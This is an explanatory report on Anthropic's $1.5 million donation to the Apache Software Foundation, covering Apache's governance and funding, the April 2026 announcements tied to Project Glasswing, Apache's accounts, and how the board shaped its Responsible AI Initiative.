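# Anthropic's $1.5 million donation to the Apache Software Foundation

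## How the Apache Software Foundation works and who pays for it

On 7 April 2026 the Apache Software Foundation announced a $1.5 million donation from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. A day later the foundation launched a Responsible AI Initiative with a funding goal of $10 million. It described Anthropic's donation and $250,000 from Alpha-Omega, which funds open source security, as seed funding for the initiative.

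Anthropic is a public benefit corporation in San Francisco that describes itself as an AI safety company. The Apache Software Foundation (ASF, or simply Apache) is a US nonprofit that gives a legal and technical home to open source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. It grew out of a loose group of programmers who began trading fixes in the 1990s for a web server program from NCSA, an American supercomputing centre. The group gave direct access to the code to people whose patches had earned its trust. Other projects formed around the server, and in 1999 the group set up the foundation as a 501(c)(3) public charity, which lets US donors deduct their gifts from tax. According to *How it works*, the foundation's guide to its structure, the founders wanted shared hardware and business services, a legal entity that could accept donations, protection for volunteers against lawsuits,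 and protection for the Apache name.

The Apache Software Foundation is now a large organization with a small budget. Its *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026), which covers May 2025 to April 2026, lists 302 projects and 10,225 committers, the people who can change a project's code directly. The projects issued 1,709 software releases that year, while the foundation's annual budget was nearly $3 million.

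### What Apache provides, and who relies on it

Apache projects' code is written by volunteers and by employees of companies that use the software, and Apache does not pay them for it. The foundation provides repositories, mailing lists, bug trackers, web servers, and the build systems that turn source code into working programs and test them. It has no offices. A small paid staff and contractors keep the services running, with help from volunteers.

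The foundation provides legal protection through its release process. A project's governing committee must vote on each release, and the vote makes the release an act of the foundation rather than of the person who prepared it. Apache considers this vote central to its defence against litigation. It is also building a common platform for checking and publishing releases.

The foundation also handles part of its projects' security centrally. A foundation-wide committee receives reports of possible vulnerabilities, about 114 emails a day in FY2026, does an initial sort, and works with the affected projects on the rest. A paid administrator tracks each report. The need for this became public in 2021, when researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, an Apache library that most Java applications use to record events. *ASF Sponsorship 2026*, the foundation's slide deck for prospective sponsors, notes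 that more than a month after the fix came out, people were still downloading the unpatched version over 10,000 times an hour. Sponsors' money paid for consultants to prepare Apache's testimony to a US Senate committee, and the security team retained a paid manager to organise incoming reports.

AI companies are among the heavy users of Apache software. Kafka carries streams of messages between programs, Spark spreads large data-processing jobs over many machines, and Airflow starts the steps of a data workflow in the right order and at the right time. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, uses all three. *Airflow at OpenAI*, a talk by two of its engineers, Zhang and Wang, explains that teams at the company first chose their own scheduling tools, which made production work harder, and then moved to Airflow as a shared system. Airflow became "mission-critical" faster than the engineers' own team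 could grow. According to the talk's summary, it coordinates thousands of workflows at OpenAI, some of which launch Spark jobs.

Kafka handles data at an earlier stage. *StreamLink*, by Richardson, describes an OpenAI system that moves more than 100 gibibytes of data a second from Kafka into tables, for 2,000 datasets and more than 20 internal teams. Richardson lists model training and evaluation among the reasons for wanting such data fresh. The system runs on Flink, another Apache project, and some of the tables use the format of Iceberg, also an Apache project. *Changing engines mid-flight*, a companion talk by Richardson and Wilson, describes how OpenAI replaces whole Kafka clusters without losing a message.

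The evidence on Anthropic itself is thinner and comes from job advertisements. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Data Infrastructure* lists Airflow and Spark among the technologies the company uses. In *Staff Infrastructure Engineer, Pre-training*, an advertisement for a post preparing web-scale data for model training, Anthropic asks for hands-on experience with distributed computing, "particularly Apache Spark". These postings are good evidence that Anthropic uses Apache software, but they don't show how much of its work would stop without it.

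Neither company owes Apache anything for this, because the Apache licence allows free commercial use. Even heavy use of the software brings the foundation no income unless the user chooses to donate.

### Who decides

Apache separates control of code from control of money. Each project has a Project Management Committee (PMC), drawn from the project's committers, which alone controls its technical direction. The PMC approves releases, elects new committers and chooses its own new members. Most decisions need only a few votes in favour and none against, without a formal count. A PMC member who votes against a proposal must give detailed reasons or suggest an alternative, and the group then looks for a solution everyone can accept.

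The foundation legally belongs to its members. Existing members nominate and elect new ones from among committers who have contributed to Apache beyond a single project. The foundation had 1,188 members in FY2026, including 45 new ones. Like shareholders, they elect a board of nine directors every year. The Apache Software Foundation reported that six directors kept their seats and three newcomers joined them in the election for 2026–2027.

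The board manages the foundation's funds, trademarks and equipment, allocates resources to projects, and appoints the officers, including the chair of every PMC. PMCs report to the board each quarter, and it can close one down by resolution. According to the foundation, however, the board "does not provide technical governance". The directors and officers who receive a gift to the foundation therefore have no say, in those roles, over which features go into Kafka or Spark. They can decide which shared services, staff and tools all the projects get, so a large donation would be most likely to make a difference there.

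The Apache Software Foundation requires vendor neutrality, which means that no company controls an Apache project, whatever it pays or contributes. Only individuals, not corporations, may take part in project management or other governance, and committers and directors hold their roles regardless of their current employer. Apache also expects each Project Management Committee (PMC) to be visibly independent, because a project that favours one vendor will put off contributors who work for that vendor's competitors.

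Many committers work on Apache projects on their employers' time. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Success at Apache*, a committer on Tomcat, a server for Java web applications, argues that this arrangement succeeds because they must still act for the community, not their employer. The committer, who spent about the first five years on Tomcat as an unpaid volunteer, credits this rule with making companies willing to cooperate on the project. New projects learn the same practice before they gain full status. The foundation's *Vendor Neutrality*, a training guide, advises them to disclose employers in nominations and votes, and to aim for a committee in which no single employer has majority control.

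The rule may not always hold in practice. An undated letter to Apache's members, also titled *Vendor Neutrality*, reports that more and more projects are each very obviously dominated by a single company, often without any bad intent. This is one insider's impression, so it can't show how common the problem is. The problem it describes is companies' conduct inside particular projects, which is a different kind of involvement from donating to the central foundation.

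### How money comes in

Apache takes no government funding. It had 62 sponsors in FY2026, and it also accepts one-off gifts, donated services and conference-related payments. These forms of support differ mainly in how much the giver can specify.

| Way of giving | Size and term | What the giver may specify | What the giver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| General sponsorship | $6,000 (Bronze), $25,000 (Silver), $50,000 (Gold) or $125,000 (Platinum) a year | Nothing; the money enters the general fund | Name or logo on the thanks page and in the annual report; a joint press release at Platinum level |
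| Targeted sponsorship | Cash or services, with the same four levels; three-year commitment | A purpose that Apache approves in advance | The same recognition as a general sponsor at that level |
| Sponsorship of an ASF Initiative | A form of targeted sponsorship, also for three years | Support for a foundation-wide programme that Apache has designed | The same recognition as a targeted sponsor |
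| Charitable contribution | Any amount, once or at intervals | Normally nothing | A tax receipt |
| Event sponsorship | Packages for each conference | The event | Booths, speaking slots and similar publicity |

General sponsorship is the foundation's main source of funding. In the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF 2025 Year in Review* (2025), Sally Khudairi, the vice president for sponsor relations, says these payments are unrestricted and roughly 70% of the budget they support goes to infrastructure. Much of the rest goes to marketing, accounting, fundraising and travel grants. The news site FOSS Force says in *Does Acting Like Good Guys Actually Make Anthropic Good Guys?* that donors to the Linux Foundation, another large host of open source projects, often earmark gifts for particular projects, while most donations to Apache go into a shared fund.

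Targeted sponsorship is the exception, and the Apache Software Foundation has written detailed rules for it. Its *Targeted Sponsorship Policy* explains the idea with a charity baseball team. A general sponsor gives the team $100 to spend as it likes. A targeted sponsor asks what the team needs, hears that it needs bats, and gives $100 for bats. The team spends $85 on bats and $15 on general costs such as accounting and storage. Apache likewise requires at least 15% of any targeted cash to go to general services that support the agreed goal. The need must come from Apache, and the vice president for fundraising must approve the arrangement before the money arrives.

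The Apache Software Foundation limits what the money can buy. The fuller text of the policy lists cloud credits and hackathons among the purposes the foundation can approve, and documentation and pay for release managers among those open to discussion. It marks "developing code" as highly unlikely. A company that wants a feature in an Apache project is therefore expected to have its own engineers propose it to the PMC, like anyone else.

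The time limits are harder to reconcile, because Apache asks targeted sponsors to commit for three years but its policy is to try to spend each cash grant within 12 months. After that, it may move any leftover money to general operations. Apache presumably expects sponsors to pay in yearly instalments, and these rules may not suit a single large gift.

Charitable contributions have far fewer published rules than sponsorships. The Apache Software Foundation's *Our Sponsorship Program* directs companies that don't want a sponsorship to an online donation form, and calls ordinary gifts of this kind "non-directed". Larger gifts go through the fundraising team. Anthropic's gift is not clearly a contribution or a sponsorship, because Apache called the money a charitable contribution but described the initiative it seeded as a targeted sponsorship effort.

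### The Tooling Initiative as a model

Apache had used seed money to start a larger programme once before. In March 2025 the Apache Software Foundation (2025) opened a fundraising programme called ASF Initiatives, to pay for work that would serve all its projects but that its ordinary budget did not cover. The first was the Tooling Initiative, to build software that helps projects automate repetitive tasks and release code more securely. It was partly a response to new rules, particularly the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products. Apache said the work would add $500,000 to its annual budget.

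Alpha-Omega, a grant-making project, provided the first funds. FOSS Force's *Apache Spins Anthropic’s $1.5M Into ‘Responsible AI’ Initiative* (2026) identifies it as a Linux Foundation project, and its stated mission is to "catalyze sustainable security improvements in open source software". Co-founder Michael Winser said Alpha-Omega chose Apache because common tools at one foundation can change practice across hundreds of projects. Alpha-Omega and Apache both presented the money as a start and invited others to join.

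The work's main product, Apache Trusted Releases, is a platform that takes a project through the steps of a release: uploading files, checking signatures, running the committee's vote and recording what was distributed. It also handles software bills of materials, which are lists of the components inside a program. In one real case, the team's repair tool cut the number of elements missing from such a list from 2,715 to 10. The team also found 30 Apache-linked GitHub accounts that an outsider might have been able to take over, and helped to fix them. According to the sponsor deck, the work was staffed by a vice president, two paid contractors and volunteers. The platform was still in alpha testing at the end of 2025, so most projects had not yet benefited.

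Apache also had to raise the rest of the money. Its undated *ASF Initiatives* page shows 33% progress towards a three-year goal. If that goal is three times the yearly $500,000, it is $1.5 million, the same amount as Anthropic's donation, and Apache had raised about $500,000 of it when it posted the figure.

The Responsible AI Initiative used the same arrangement in April 2026. Alpha-Omega was again among the first funders, the initiative was to run for at least three years, and other sponsors were invited to join. Its $10 million over three years comes to about $3.3 million a year, which is more than six times the yearly cost of the Tooling Initiative and more than Apache's annual budget.

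## What the announcements of April 2026 said

Anthropic and Apache described the $1.5 million in three announcements over two days. On 7 April Apache presented it as general support for its infrastructure, and Anthropic presented it as part of Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme it launched that day. On 8 April Apache presented the same money as the start of the Responsible AI Initiative.

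### General support for infrastructure

In its first release, the Apache Software Foundation said the donation would help fund its "ongoing investment in infrastructure", such as build systems, security processes, project services and community support, all of which it already provided to its projects. The release included no breakdown of the money or timetable for spending it, and no mention of the initiative or Glasswing.

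In its release, Apache cited AI as a reason for the gift but did not list any AI work among the things the gift would pay for. It argued that AI was helping to speed up software development, making trusted and independent infrastructure more necessary. Vitaly Gudanets, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said that AI is built on decades of open source infrastructure and called the donation a direct investment in systems that AI depends on. This is partly an argument from self-interest, and it is plausible because Anthropic asks its engineers for experience with Apache Spark.

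Ruth Suehle, Apache's president, gave a reason for donating that would apply to any large donor. She said nobody notices open source software when it works, but keeping it reliable takes sustained investment from every part of the industry that depends on it.

Journalists understood the terms of the gift differently. It's FOSS's *Anthropic Just Handed Apache $1.5M to Secure the Open Source Stack* described the money as "earmarked" for the purposes Apache listed. FOSS Force instead referred to Apache's general fund. It also asked whether Anthropic was repaying the open source world or buying goodwill, at a time when the company was already winning public favour by refusing to relax its limits on military uses of Claude. Apache had not used the word "earmarked", and its phrase "help fund" could describe either a restricted or an unrestricted gift.

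### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

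Anthropic expected that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would not use them safely, so it gave the model to defenders first. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it in their security work. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could use it to scan their own code and open source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, plus $4 million in donations to what it called open source security organisations.

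The $1.5 million for Apache was part of that $4 million. The other $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, another open source security body. Anthropic said these donations would help open source maintainers "to respond to this changing landscape". The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* also lists the Apache donation as part of the programme and gives the same reason.

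The reasoning is that a model that finds thousands of flaws creates work for whoever has to check the reports and write the fixes, and in open source projects those people are often volunteers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June, reported that the programme's first partners, about 50 in all, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, and in October it announced that members would move to a new system of access tiers for security professionals.

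Apache was not one of the eleven launch partners, and Anthropic did not describe its donation as including access to Mythos Preview. It told maintainers who wanted access to apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source. The announcement connects the donation to Glasswing by its purpose and its budget, and gives no sign that Apache had to do anything for Glasswing in return.

### The Responsible AI Initiative

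On 8 April, the Apache Software Foundation announced $1.75 million in seed money, including $1.5 million from Anthropic. That left $8.25 million of its $10 million goal still to raise. Apache invited other AI companies to contribute and said it would also accept donated access to models, platforms and tools.

The second donor, Alpha-Omega, also had a recent connection with Anthropic. It gave the initiative $250,000 one day after Anthropic announced the $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. None of the announcements links the two sums, and Alpha-Omega had paid for the start of the Tooling Initiative a year earlier, so it may well have used other money. Still, its contribution is weaker evidence of independent support than it first appears.

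In its *Responsible AI Initiative*, the Apache Software Foundation is mainly concerned with the software underneath AI systems, although "responsible AI" often refers to how those systems treat the people they affect. On its standing page for the initiative, the foundation argues that AI is "only as responsible as the systems it runs on", and says the initiative will keep those systems secure, transparent and governed for the public good. On the initiative's own website, it adds a second aim of helping its projects adopt AI responsibly. In its guidelines for doing so, it stresses human oversight, respect for software licences, security and documentation.

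Apache promised three kinds of support. The first was access to AI models and tooling. Projects could use existing language and code models, and Apache would try the models out in shared services such as its security team and the Tooling Initiative. This was the most concrete of the three promises, because a shared team had already begun work of this kind. The *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 15 April report that the tooling team had completed an AI-driven security audit of Apache Trusted Releases, the release platform. The audit found 180 issues, nine of them critical, and the team had closed all nine.

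Apache also made a much vaguer promise of "project-level ecosystem support". It said it would help AI-focused projects speed up the development of production-ready AI, and listed almost every layer of an AI system, from data pipelines and storage to search and deep learning. It did not name any projects or explain what they would receive. Apache is reluctant to pay for code, so cloud credits or hackathons seem more likely than paid developers.

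The last promise was about community events. Apache planned a "Responsible AI" track at Community Over Code, its annual conference, along with hackathons, meetups and a presence at other industry conferences. It also said it might offer scholarships and travel support to help more people attend.

Sally Khudairi, the vice president for sponsor relations, said the initiative was a response to AI systems' dependence on Apache projects. Khudairi said projects "deeply embedded in AI systems" would get better access to the models and resources they needed to remain secure, transparent and governed in the public interest. This was a smaller group than Suehle had described a day earlier, when making the case for infrastructure that serves every Apache project. Apache did not explain how it would decide which projects belonged to the smaller group.

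These plans soon changed. In June the board considered a draft resolution, the Apache Software Foundation's *Create the Responsible AI Executive Committee* (2026), that repeated the three promises almost word for word. But the foundation's *Special Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that in July the board gave the officer in charge a remit centred on policies and best practices for using AI.

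### Whether Apache redirected the money

The three descriptions are closest on security, and furthest apart on support for AI-focused projects.

| Area | Apache Software Foundation, 7 April | Anthropic, 7 April | Apache Software Foundation, 8 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Security processes | Help for maintainers as AI finds more flaws | AI models for the security team |
| Building and releasing software | Build systems | Not mentioned | AI models for the Tooling Initiative |
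| Other shared services | Project services | Not mentioned | Access to AI models for projects |
| AI-focused projects | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Support across all layers of an AI system |
| Community | Community support | Not mentioned | Conference track, hackathons, possible travel support |

If Apache bought AI models to help its security team sort incoming reports, that would fit all three descriptions. The tooling work also fits both of Apache's announcements, since Apache Trusted Releases is part of the system projects use to publish software. A conference track on responsible AI might count as community support, but few readers of Apache's first announcement would have expected one. Readers would not have expected special help for AI-focused projects either, because Apache had described services for all of its roughly 300 projects.

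Under either description, part of the money might go to general services. If Apache applied its 15% rule for targeted cash to Anthropic's gift, at least $225,000 would go to those services.

FOSS Force was suspicious of the change, writing that the second release announced what Apache "wasn't saying" in the first and that an infrastructure grant had "quietly become seed money". It was right that Apache had left something out, but "quietly" is harder to defend, since Apache issued a press release about it the next day. The more serious possibility is that Apache had agreed to spend the money on infrastructure and then changed its mind.

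Apache's own records make that unlikely. In the Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* for May 2026, Brian Proffitt, the vice president for marketing and publicity, reports that Apache prepared the first release with Anthropic's press staff and the second with press staff from both Anthropic and Alpha-Omega. Anthropic therefore took part in the announcement and knew how Apache would describe its gift. Proffitt doesn't say when the work began, but three organisations could hardly have agreed on a $10 million programme and a press release overnight, so the second release was almost certainly in preparation when the first came out.

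Other remarks by Apache's officers suggest the same thing, though less strongly. At the board meeting on 15 April, Suehle thanked everyone who had made the initiative "and related donations" happen, and said they had pulled the work together very quickly. The treasurer, Craig McClanahan, described the $1.5 million, which Apache had invoiced in March, as a contribution "to the Responsible AI Initiative". Both spoke a week after the launch, so their words may reflect the gift's public description rather than its original terms.

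The May fundraising report is less clear. It says that Apache had facilitated its largest corporate charitable contribution and "used those funds to seed" the initiative. That could mean that Anthropic gave the money without restrictions and Apache chose to spend it on the initiative. McClanahan had also asked in April whether the board wanted to track spending against the contribution, which Apache normally does only for targeted donations. The question would have been odd if everyone already understood the gift to be restricted. But even if Apache chose the purpose itself, it would have been deciding how to use an unrestricted gift, not diverting money that Anthropic had given for something else.

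Talks with Anthropic may have started some weeks earlier. The Apache Software Foundation's *Executive Session* (2026) records that the fundraising team privately showed the board a sponsorship proposal on 18 February, seven weeks before the announcements. This was urgent because the team was due to speak to the potential sponsor that Friday. The foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) for March record that the team updated the newly elected board a month later, again in private. The board took no decision either time, and the records do not name the sponsor. It could have been Anthropic, given the timing, but Apache was also negotiating with other sponsors.

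The most likely reason Apache issued two releases is the Glasswing launch. Anthropic included the Apache donation in its 7 April announcement, so the gift would become public that day whether or not Apache was ready to present the initiative. By announcing the donation first, Apache could give Anthropic separate publicity and then use the next day's release to ask other companies for money. In the report, Proffitt thanks the marketing team for handling "embargoed news" in April, which fits this explanation, but does not identify the news.

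Neither Anthropic nor Apache appears to have published the gift agreement, which would show whether Anthropic required Apache to spend the money on the initiative or on security, or let it spend the money freely. The press releases do not settle this, because both organisations wrote them for publicity and did not have to include the terms. It is also unclear from the releases which side first suggested the initiative, and what would happen to the $1.5 million if Apache failed to raise the rest.

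## What Apache's accounts show

Apache invoiced Anthropic for the $1.5 million in March 2026, before either organisation announced the gift. Craig McClanahan, the treasurer, recorded it that month as a one-time contribution, and Apache received the money in April. Bob Paulin, the vice president for fundraising, reports in the board minutes for May that it was the largest single cash contribution Apache had received. His comparison excludes the services that companies also give Apache.

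Apache's fiscal year ends on 30 April, so the whole gift counts as FY2026 income even though Apache had only a few weeks to spend any of it. This makes FY2026 look unusually good, and later years will look worse as Apache spends the money.

### The effect on the year's result

The table uses figures from the Apache Software Foundation's FY2026 annual report. The last column excludes Anthropic's gift and leaves everything else the same.

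| | FY2025 | FY2026 | FY2026 without the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public donations | $112,079 | $1,754,575 | $254,575 |
| Sponsorship | $1,830,147 | $1,899,909 | $1,899,909 |
| Total revenue | $2,080,861 | $3,873,784 | $2,373,784 |
| Total expenses | $2,279,270 | $2,509,369 | $2,509,369 |
| Net income | -$114,471 | $1,449,730 | -$50,270 |

Net income is slightly higher than revenue minus expenses because Apache lists the returns on its financial reserve separately.

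The gift made up about 39% of Apache's revenue and equalled about 60% of a year's expenses. Without it, Apache would have lost about $50,000 that year. That is 2% of its spending and less than half of the previous year's loss, so Apache did not need the gift to get through FY2026.

This calculation assumes that Apache would have spent and raised the same amounts without the gift, which is fair for a gift that came so late in the year. The calculation leaves out Alpha-Omega's $250,000, which may also have been part of FY2026 revenue. Apache probably recorded at least some of that money under another heading or in the next fiscal year. Public donations other than Anthropic's came to $254,575, so if they included all of Alpha-Omega's money, only $4,575 would be left for other donations, and the fundraising reports for March and April alone list $6,272 in online donations. If all of Alpha-Omega's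 money was in FY2026 revenue, the loss without both gifts would have been about $300,000.

The gift looks more important when compared with several years of Apache's finances. Sponsorship brought in $1.94 million in FY2024, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *FY2025 Annual Report* (2025), and slightly less in FY2026, while expenses rose by 16%. Sponsorship equaled 90% of expenses in FY2024, 80% in FY2025 and 76% in FY2026. Anthropic's donation matches nine months of sponsorship income, but a one-time gift can only temporarily fill the gap between sponsorship and expenses.

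Apache's cash position also depended on the gift more than its net income did. Cash rose by about $856,000 during the year, to $3.74 million, but would have fallen by about $644,000 without the gift. The difference between cash and income arose mainly because some of the sponsorship income Apache counted in FY2026 had been billed or collected earlier. Apache also had more unpaid invoices at the end of the year and had paid more of its own bills in advance. Without the gift, it would still have had about $2.2 million in cash and another $2.2 million in its reserve. Part of the cash was already committed, but this would have been a comfortable position for an organisation that spends $2.5 million a year.

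Apache almost certainly moved the pay of its infrastructure staff to a new line in its accounts, "Foundation Staffing", of $1.58 million. That would explain why its reported infrastructure spending fell from $1.46 million to $109,000 in the same year that it accepted a large donation for infrastructure. The two lines together come to $1.69 million, more than Apache spent on infrastructure the year before.

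### The next year's budget

The Apache Software Foundation's board approved a budget for FY2027 on 15 April, a week after Apache launched the Responsible AI Initiative. The minutes show planned income of $2,640,350 and planned expenses of $3,406,650, a gap of $766,300. Apache planned to spend 36% more than it had in FY2026. Staffing costs would rise by about $390,000, and infrastructure costs other than staff would rise from $109,000 to $692,000.

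According to a note in the budget, these figures did not yet include any of the initiative's money. In the next note, Apache acknowledges the gap but says "the additional funding we have signed on will cover this", since most of the expense was for staff.

The note does not identify the additional funding. It could well be the money from Anthropic and Alpha-Omega, which the previous note mentioned. If so, Apache planned to use an amount equal to about half of Anthropic's gift to balance its ordinary budget for a single year. This would fit Apache's first announcement, about general infrastructure, better than its second. But the fundraising team told the same meeting that it was bringing in a new targeted sponsor and renewing a Platinum-level one, and payments from either could have gone towards staff costs.

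The Apache Software Foundation hopes to raise $3.3 million a year for the initiative, a third more than it spent on everything in FY2026 and enough to nearly double its FY2027 budget. The $1.75 million in seed money is 17.5% of the total goal and would last about six months at that rate. Without much larger gifts from later donors, Apache would have to do less or spread the work over many more years.

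### Whether Apache tracks the spending

Apache's balance sheet offers some evidence that the foundation did not treat Anthropic's $1.5 million gift as money it could spend only on the initiative. If it had, most of the gift should have appeared at the end of April under either "restricted donations", which Apache counts as a liability, or "conditional gift". But restricted donations rose only from $127,285 to $153,234, and the conditional gift line stayed at $500,000, where it has been since at least FY2024. Apache's equity, the value of what it owns minus what it owes, rose by $1.45 million, the full amount of the year's surplus.

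The accounts therefore treat the gift as money Apache could spend freely. This supports the view that Apache itself chose to put the money into the initiative, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the treasurer was still waiting for the board to decide how to account for the gift.

McClanahan first asked about tracking the spending in April, calling it "mostly feasible, but complicated". In May he asked again, about setting up accounts for the initiative, and said Apache should create them soon if the board wanted them. So Apache had no separate accounts for its largest cash gift three weeks into the new fiscal year.

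The board's later records do not clearly answer the question. According to the Apache Software Foundation's minutes, McClanahan did not return to it in the June report, but did say that officers would start receiving detailed monthly data on spending in their areas. That data could show what the security or infrastructure team spent, but not which donor's money paid for it. In July the board created the office of Vice President, Responsible AI, but the foundation's text of the resolution has no provision for money or accounts.

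The Apache Software Foundation's *Board Meetings Schedule* lists a resolution for 19 August titled "Allocate Budget for Vice President, Responsible AI". The title gives no amount or source for the money. The board probably approved the resolution, since the schedule marks postponed ones as "tabled" and this one has no such mark. A separate budget would make it easier to see what the new officer spends, but it would not cover everything the gift might pay for, such as AI models that the security team buys from its own budget.

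Even careful tracking would not fully show what difference the gift made. If Apache used $100,000 of it to pay a security contractor it would have hired anyway, the accounts would show that money going to security, but the real effect would be to free $100,000 of Apache's other money for something else. Judging the effect requires knowing what Apache would have done without the gift, and the FY2027 budget is the closest thing to a record of that. Apache drew it up without counting the initiative's money, so spending well above the budget would suggest that the gift had paid for additional work. But if the "additional funding" in the budget note was Anthropic's gift, this comparison would be unreliable too.

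An audit could settle whether the gift was restricted, because auditors would normally check a gift this large against its written terms. McClanahan reported in June that the firm KWC had begun an audit and that audits typically took about two months. The annual report does not mention an audit, so the auditors might still reclassify the gift. Apache does not appear to have published the auditors' findings.

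### Paying for development

Apache's long-standing practice of not paying for development also limits what Anthropic's gift can buy, whether or not the gift is restricted.

In 2026, the management committee of Logging Services, the project that makes Log4j, tested the practice by asking to use targeted sponsorship money to pay some of its own members to sort security reports, manage releases and write documentation. None of this is programming in the narrow sense, and Apache's sponsorship policy allows discussion of such payments. The request was unrelated to Anthropic's gift.

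Paulin took the request to the board in May. According to the fundraising report, Apache had never done anything "that might be viewed as 'Paying for development'", and Paulin asked whether these circumstances might justify an exception. Paulin also raised a legal concern, because a US charity may not use its money for the private benefit of insiders, and Apache would be paying members of the committee that had asked for the payments. The amounts were small compared with Apache's income, but Paulin wanted to know what Apache would have to do to comply with the rules. The minutes for May and June record no decision.

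Apache does pay for technical work that serves all its projects. In March 2026, it took on another part-time contractor for its central security team. Apache may therefore pay someone to sort security reports for the foundation, but it normally doesn't pay volunteers who do the same work for a single project.

This limits how much the gift can help maintainers deal with the flaws that AI models find, which was Anthropic's reason for donating. Apache can use the money to sort reports centrally or to give projects AI models that help them write fixes. But under its current practice, it can't pay Kafka's or Log4j's maintainers to spend more hours fixing their code. That time still has to come from volunteers or from companies that employ maintainers.

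## What the board records show about the Responsible AI Initiative

For more than three months after its launch, the Responsible AI Initiative had funding but no officer in charge. On 17 June 2026, the board first considered a resolution to appoint a vice president and a 16-member committee. All nine directors attended, and they tabled (postponed) the resolution, according to the Apache Software Foundation's minutes. The foundation's board calendar lists it as tabled again on 15 July.

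At a special meeting a week later, the board approved a different text, which created only the office of Vice President, Responsible AI. The Apache Software Foundation's minutes show that six of the nine directors attended, all six voted in favour, and the meeting lasted seven minutes. Both texts named Jeff Genender as vice president but described different jobs.

| | Draft tabled on 17 June | Resolution approved on 22 July |
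|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Give the foundation and its projects access to AI models and tooling | Establish, promote and coordinate policies and best practices for using AI within the foundation |
| AI models and agents | Provide access to them | Coordinate their management |
| Support for projects, community engagement, global participation | Included | Not mentioned |
| Who has the responsibility | A vice president and a 16-member committee | A vice president |

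Neither meeting's minutes give a reason for the change.

Dropping the committee also changed who was formally responsible for the initiative. The June draft named three sitting directors and the vice presidents for infrastructure, tooling and sponsor relations among the committee's members, so the people who recruit donors would have shared responsibility with the people who run the services donors fund. Under the July resolution, one officer answers to the board, and everyone else takes part as a volunteer or through an existing job.

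The job description had narrowed the initiative, but in August Genender presented the board with a charter that again included support for the open source technologies underneath AI, along with helping Apache communities adopt AI. *What the ASF Responsible AI Initiative Has Built So Far* (Khudairi, 2026), Apache's October progress report, uses the three headings that Apache had announced in April.

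In Khudairi's report, the Tooling Initiative, which Apache started a year before Anthropic's gift, does most of the work of supplying AI tools. Its team runs LLMAO, a service that gives Apache projects metered access to large language models. It also offers Gofannon, a workbench that Apache adapted from an AI Alliance project. Gofannon is for building AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task in several steps. Another service stores what agents have learned so that others can reuse it.

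Khudairi also lists two new Apache projects as supporting the charter. Magpie makes agents that help maintainers sort bug reports and proposed changes, guide new contributors and draft fixes. Sourcelume makes tools for recording where AI training data came from. The board established Magpie in June, at the meeting where it postponed the committee, and Sourcelume in August. Magpie's supporters had put their proposal to the board in May, two months before the initiative had a vice president. Both projects fit the initiative's aims, but that is weak evidence that the initiative or Anthropic's money led to them.

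According to Khudairi, the initiative was also producing recommendations on the governance and use of "donated funds, compute time, and inference tokens". So six months after Apache received its largest cash gift, the people running the programme it had seeded were still working out how to use such donations.

### How the initiative works

The Apache Software Foundation describes the initiative mostly as a place to share resources and advice. *What we do*, a page on the initiative's website, groups the work into three activities. "Leveraging" means getting Apache projects more access to AI models and tools for uses such as security scanning. "Innovating" means starting new programmes and supporting AI-focused projects, including those in the Apache Incubator, where new projects learn Apache's practices. "Educating" means sharing good practice and helping projects with questions about licences,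 security and the origin of code.

Volunteers do this work in four streams: security, innovation, policy, and education and outreach. According to *About*, Genender is responsible for coordinating them and the initiative's resources. The policy stream is closest to the job the board described in July.

The vice president cannot tell a project what to do, because each PMC controls its own code. The foundation's *FAQ* for the initiative says its guidance does not bind projects, which "remain self-governing and adopt what is useful to them". Kafka's committee, for example, could ignore everything the initiative publishes and still receive the foundation's ordinary services.

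The initiative's website invites anyone to take part, but the foundation's *Get involved* page described the discussion list as open to ASF Members, who are far fewer than the committers. Most of the programmers the guidance was meant to help therefore could not join the main discussion. In October, Apache publicised a different address for a general mailing list, so it may since have opened the discussion to more people.

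### What Apache means by "responsible"

Apache bases the initiative on four principles. Human oversight means that people remain accountable for whatever a project accepts and releases. Licensing integrity requires contributors to respect open source licences and the origin of code. Security means that working with AI must not make a project or the foundation less safe. Documentation means recording decisions and practices openly.

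All four concern how people make software. In most other settings, "responsible AI" is about how finished AI systems affect people, including questions of fairness, bias and harm. RAI UK, a British research programme, uses the term this way and funded *Music RAI*, an international project to reduce bias in systems that generate and analyse music.

The two meanings can lead to opposite judgements of the same system. Suppose a bank uses Apache Spark to prepare data for a lending model, and the model unfairly rejects applicants from one ethnic group. This would be a serious failure of responsible AI in the usual sense, but it would not breach any of Apache's four principles if people had reviewed Spark's code, respected its licences, kept it secure and documented their decisions.

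Apache could do little about the bank in any case. Open source licences cannot forbid particular uses of the software, so the foundation cannot legally restrict Spark to fair lending models. It does have some control over how its own projects produce code, and its principles address that. In the podcast episode *The ASF Responsible AI Initiative (with Jeff Genender & Andrew Musselman)* (2026), the foundation defines "responsible" as aligning its use of AI with its mission of providing software for the public good.

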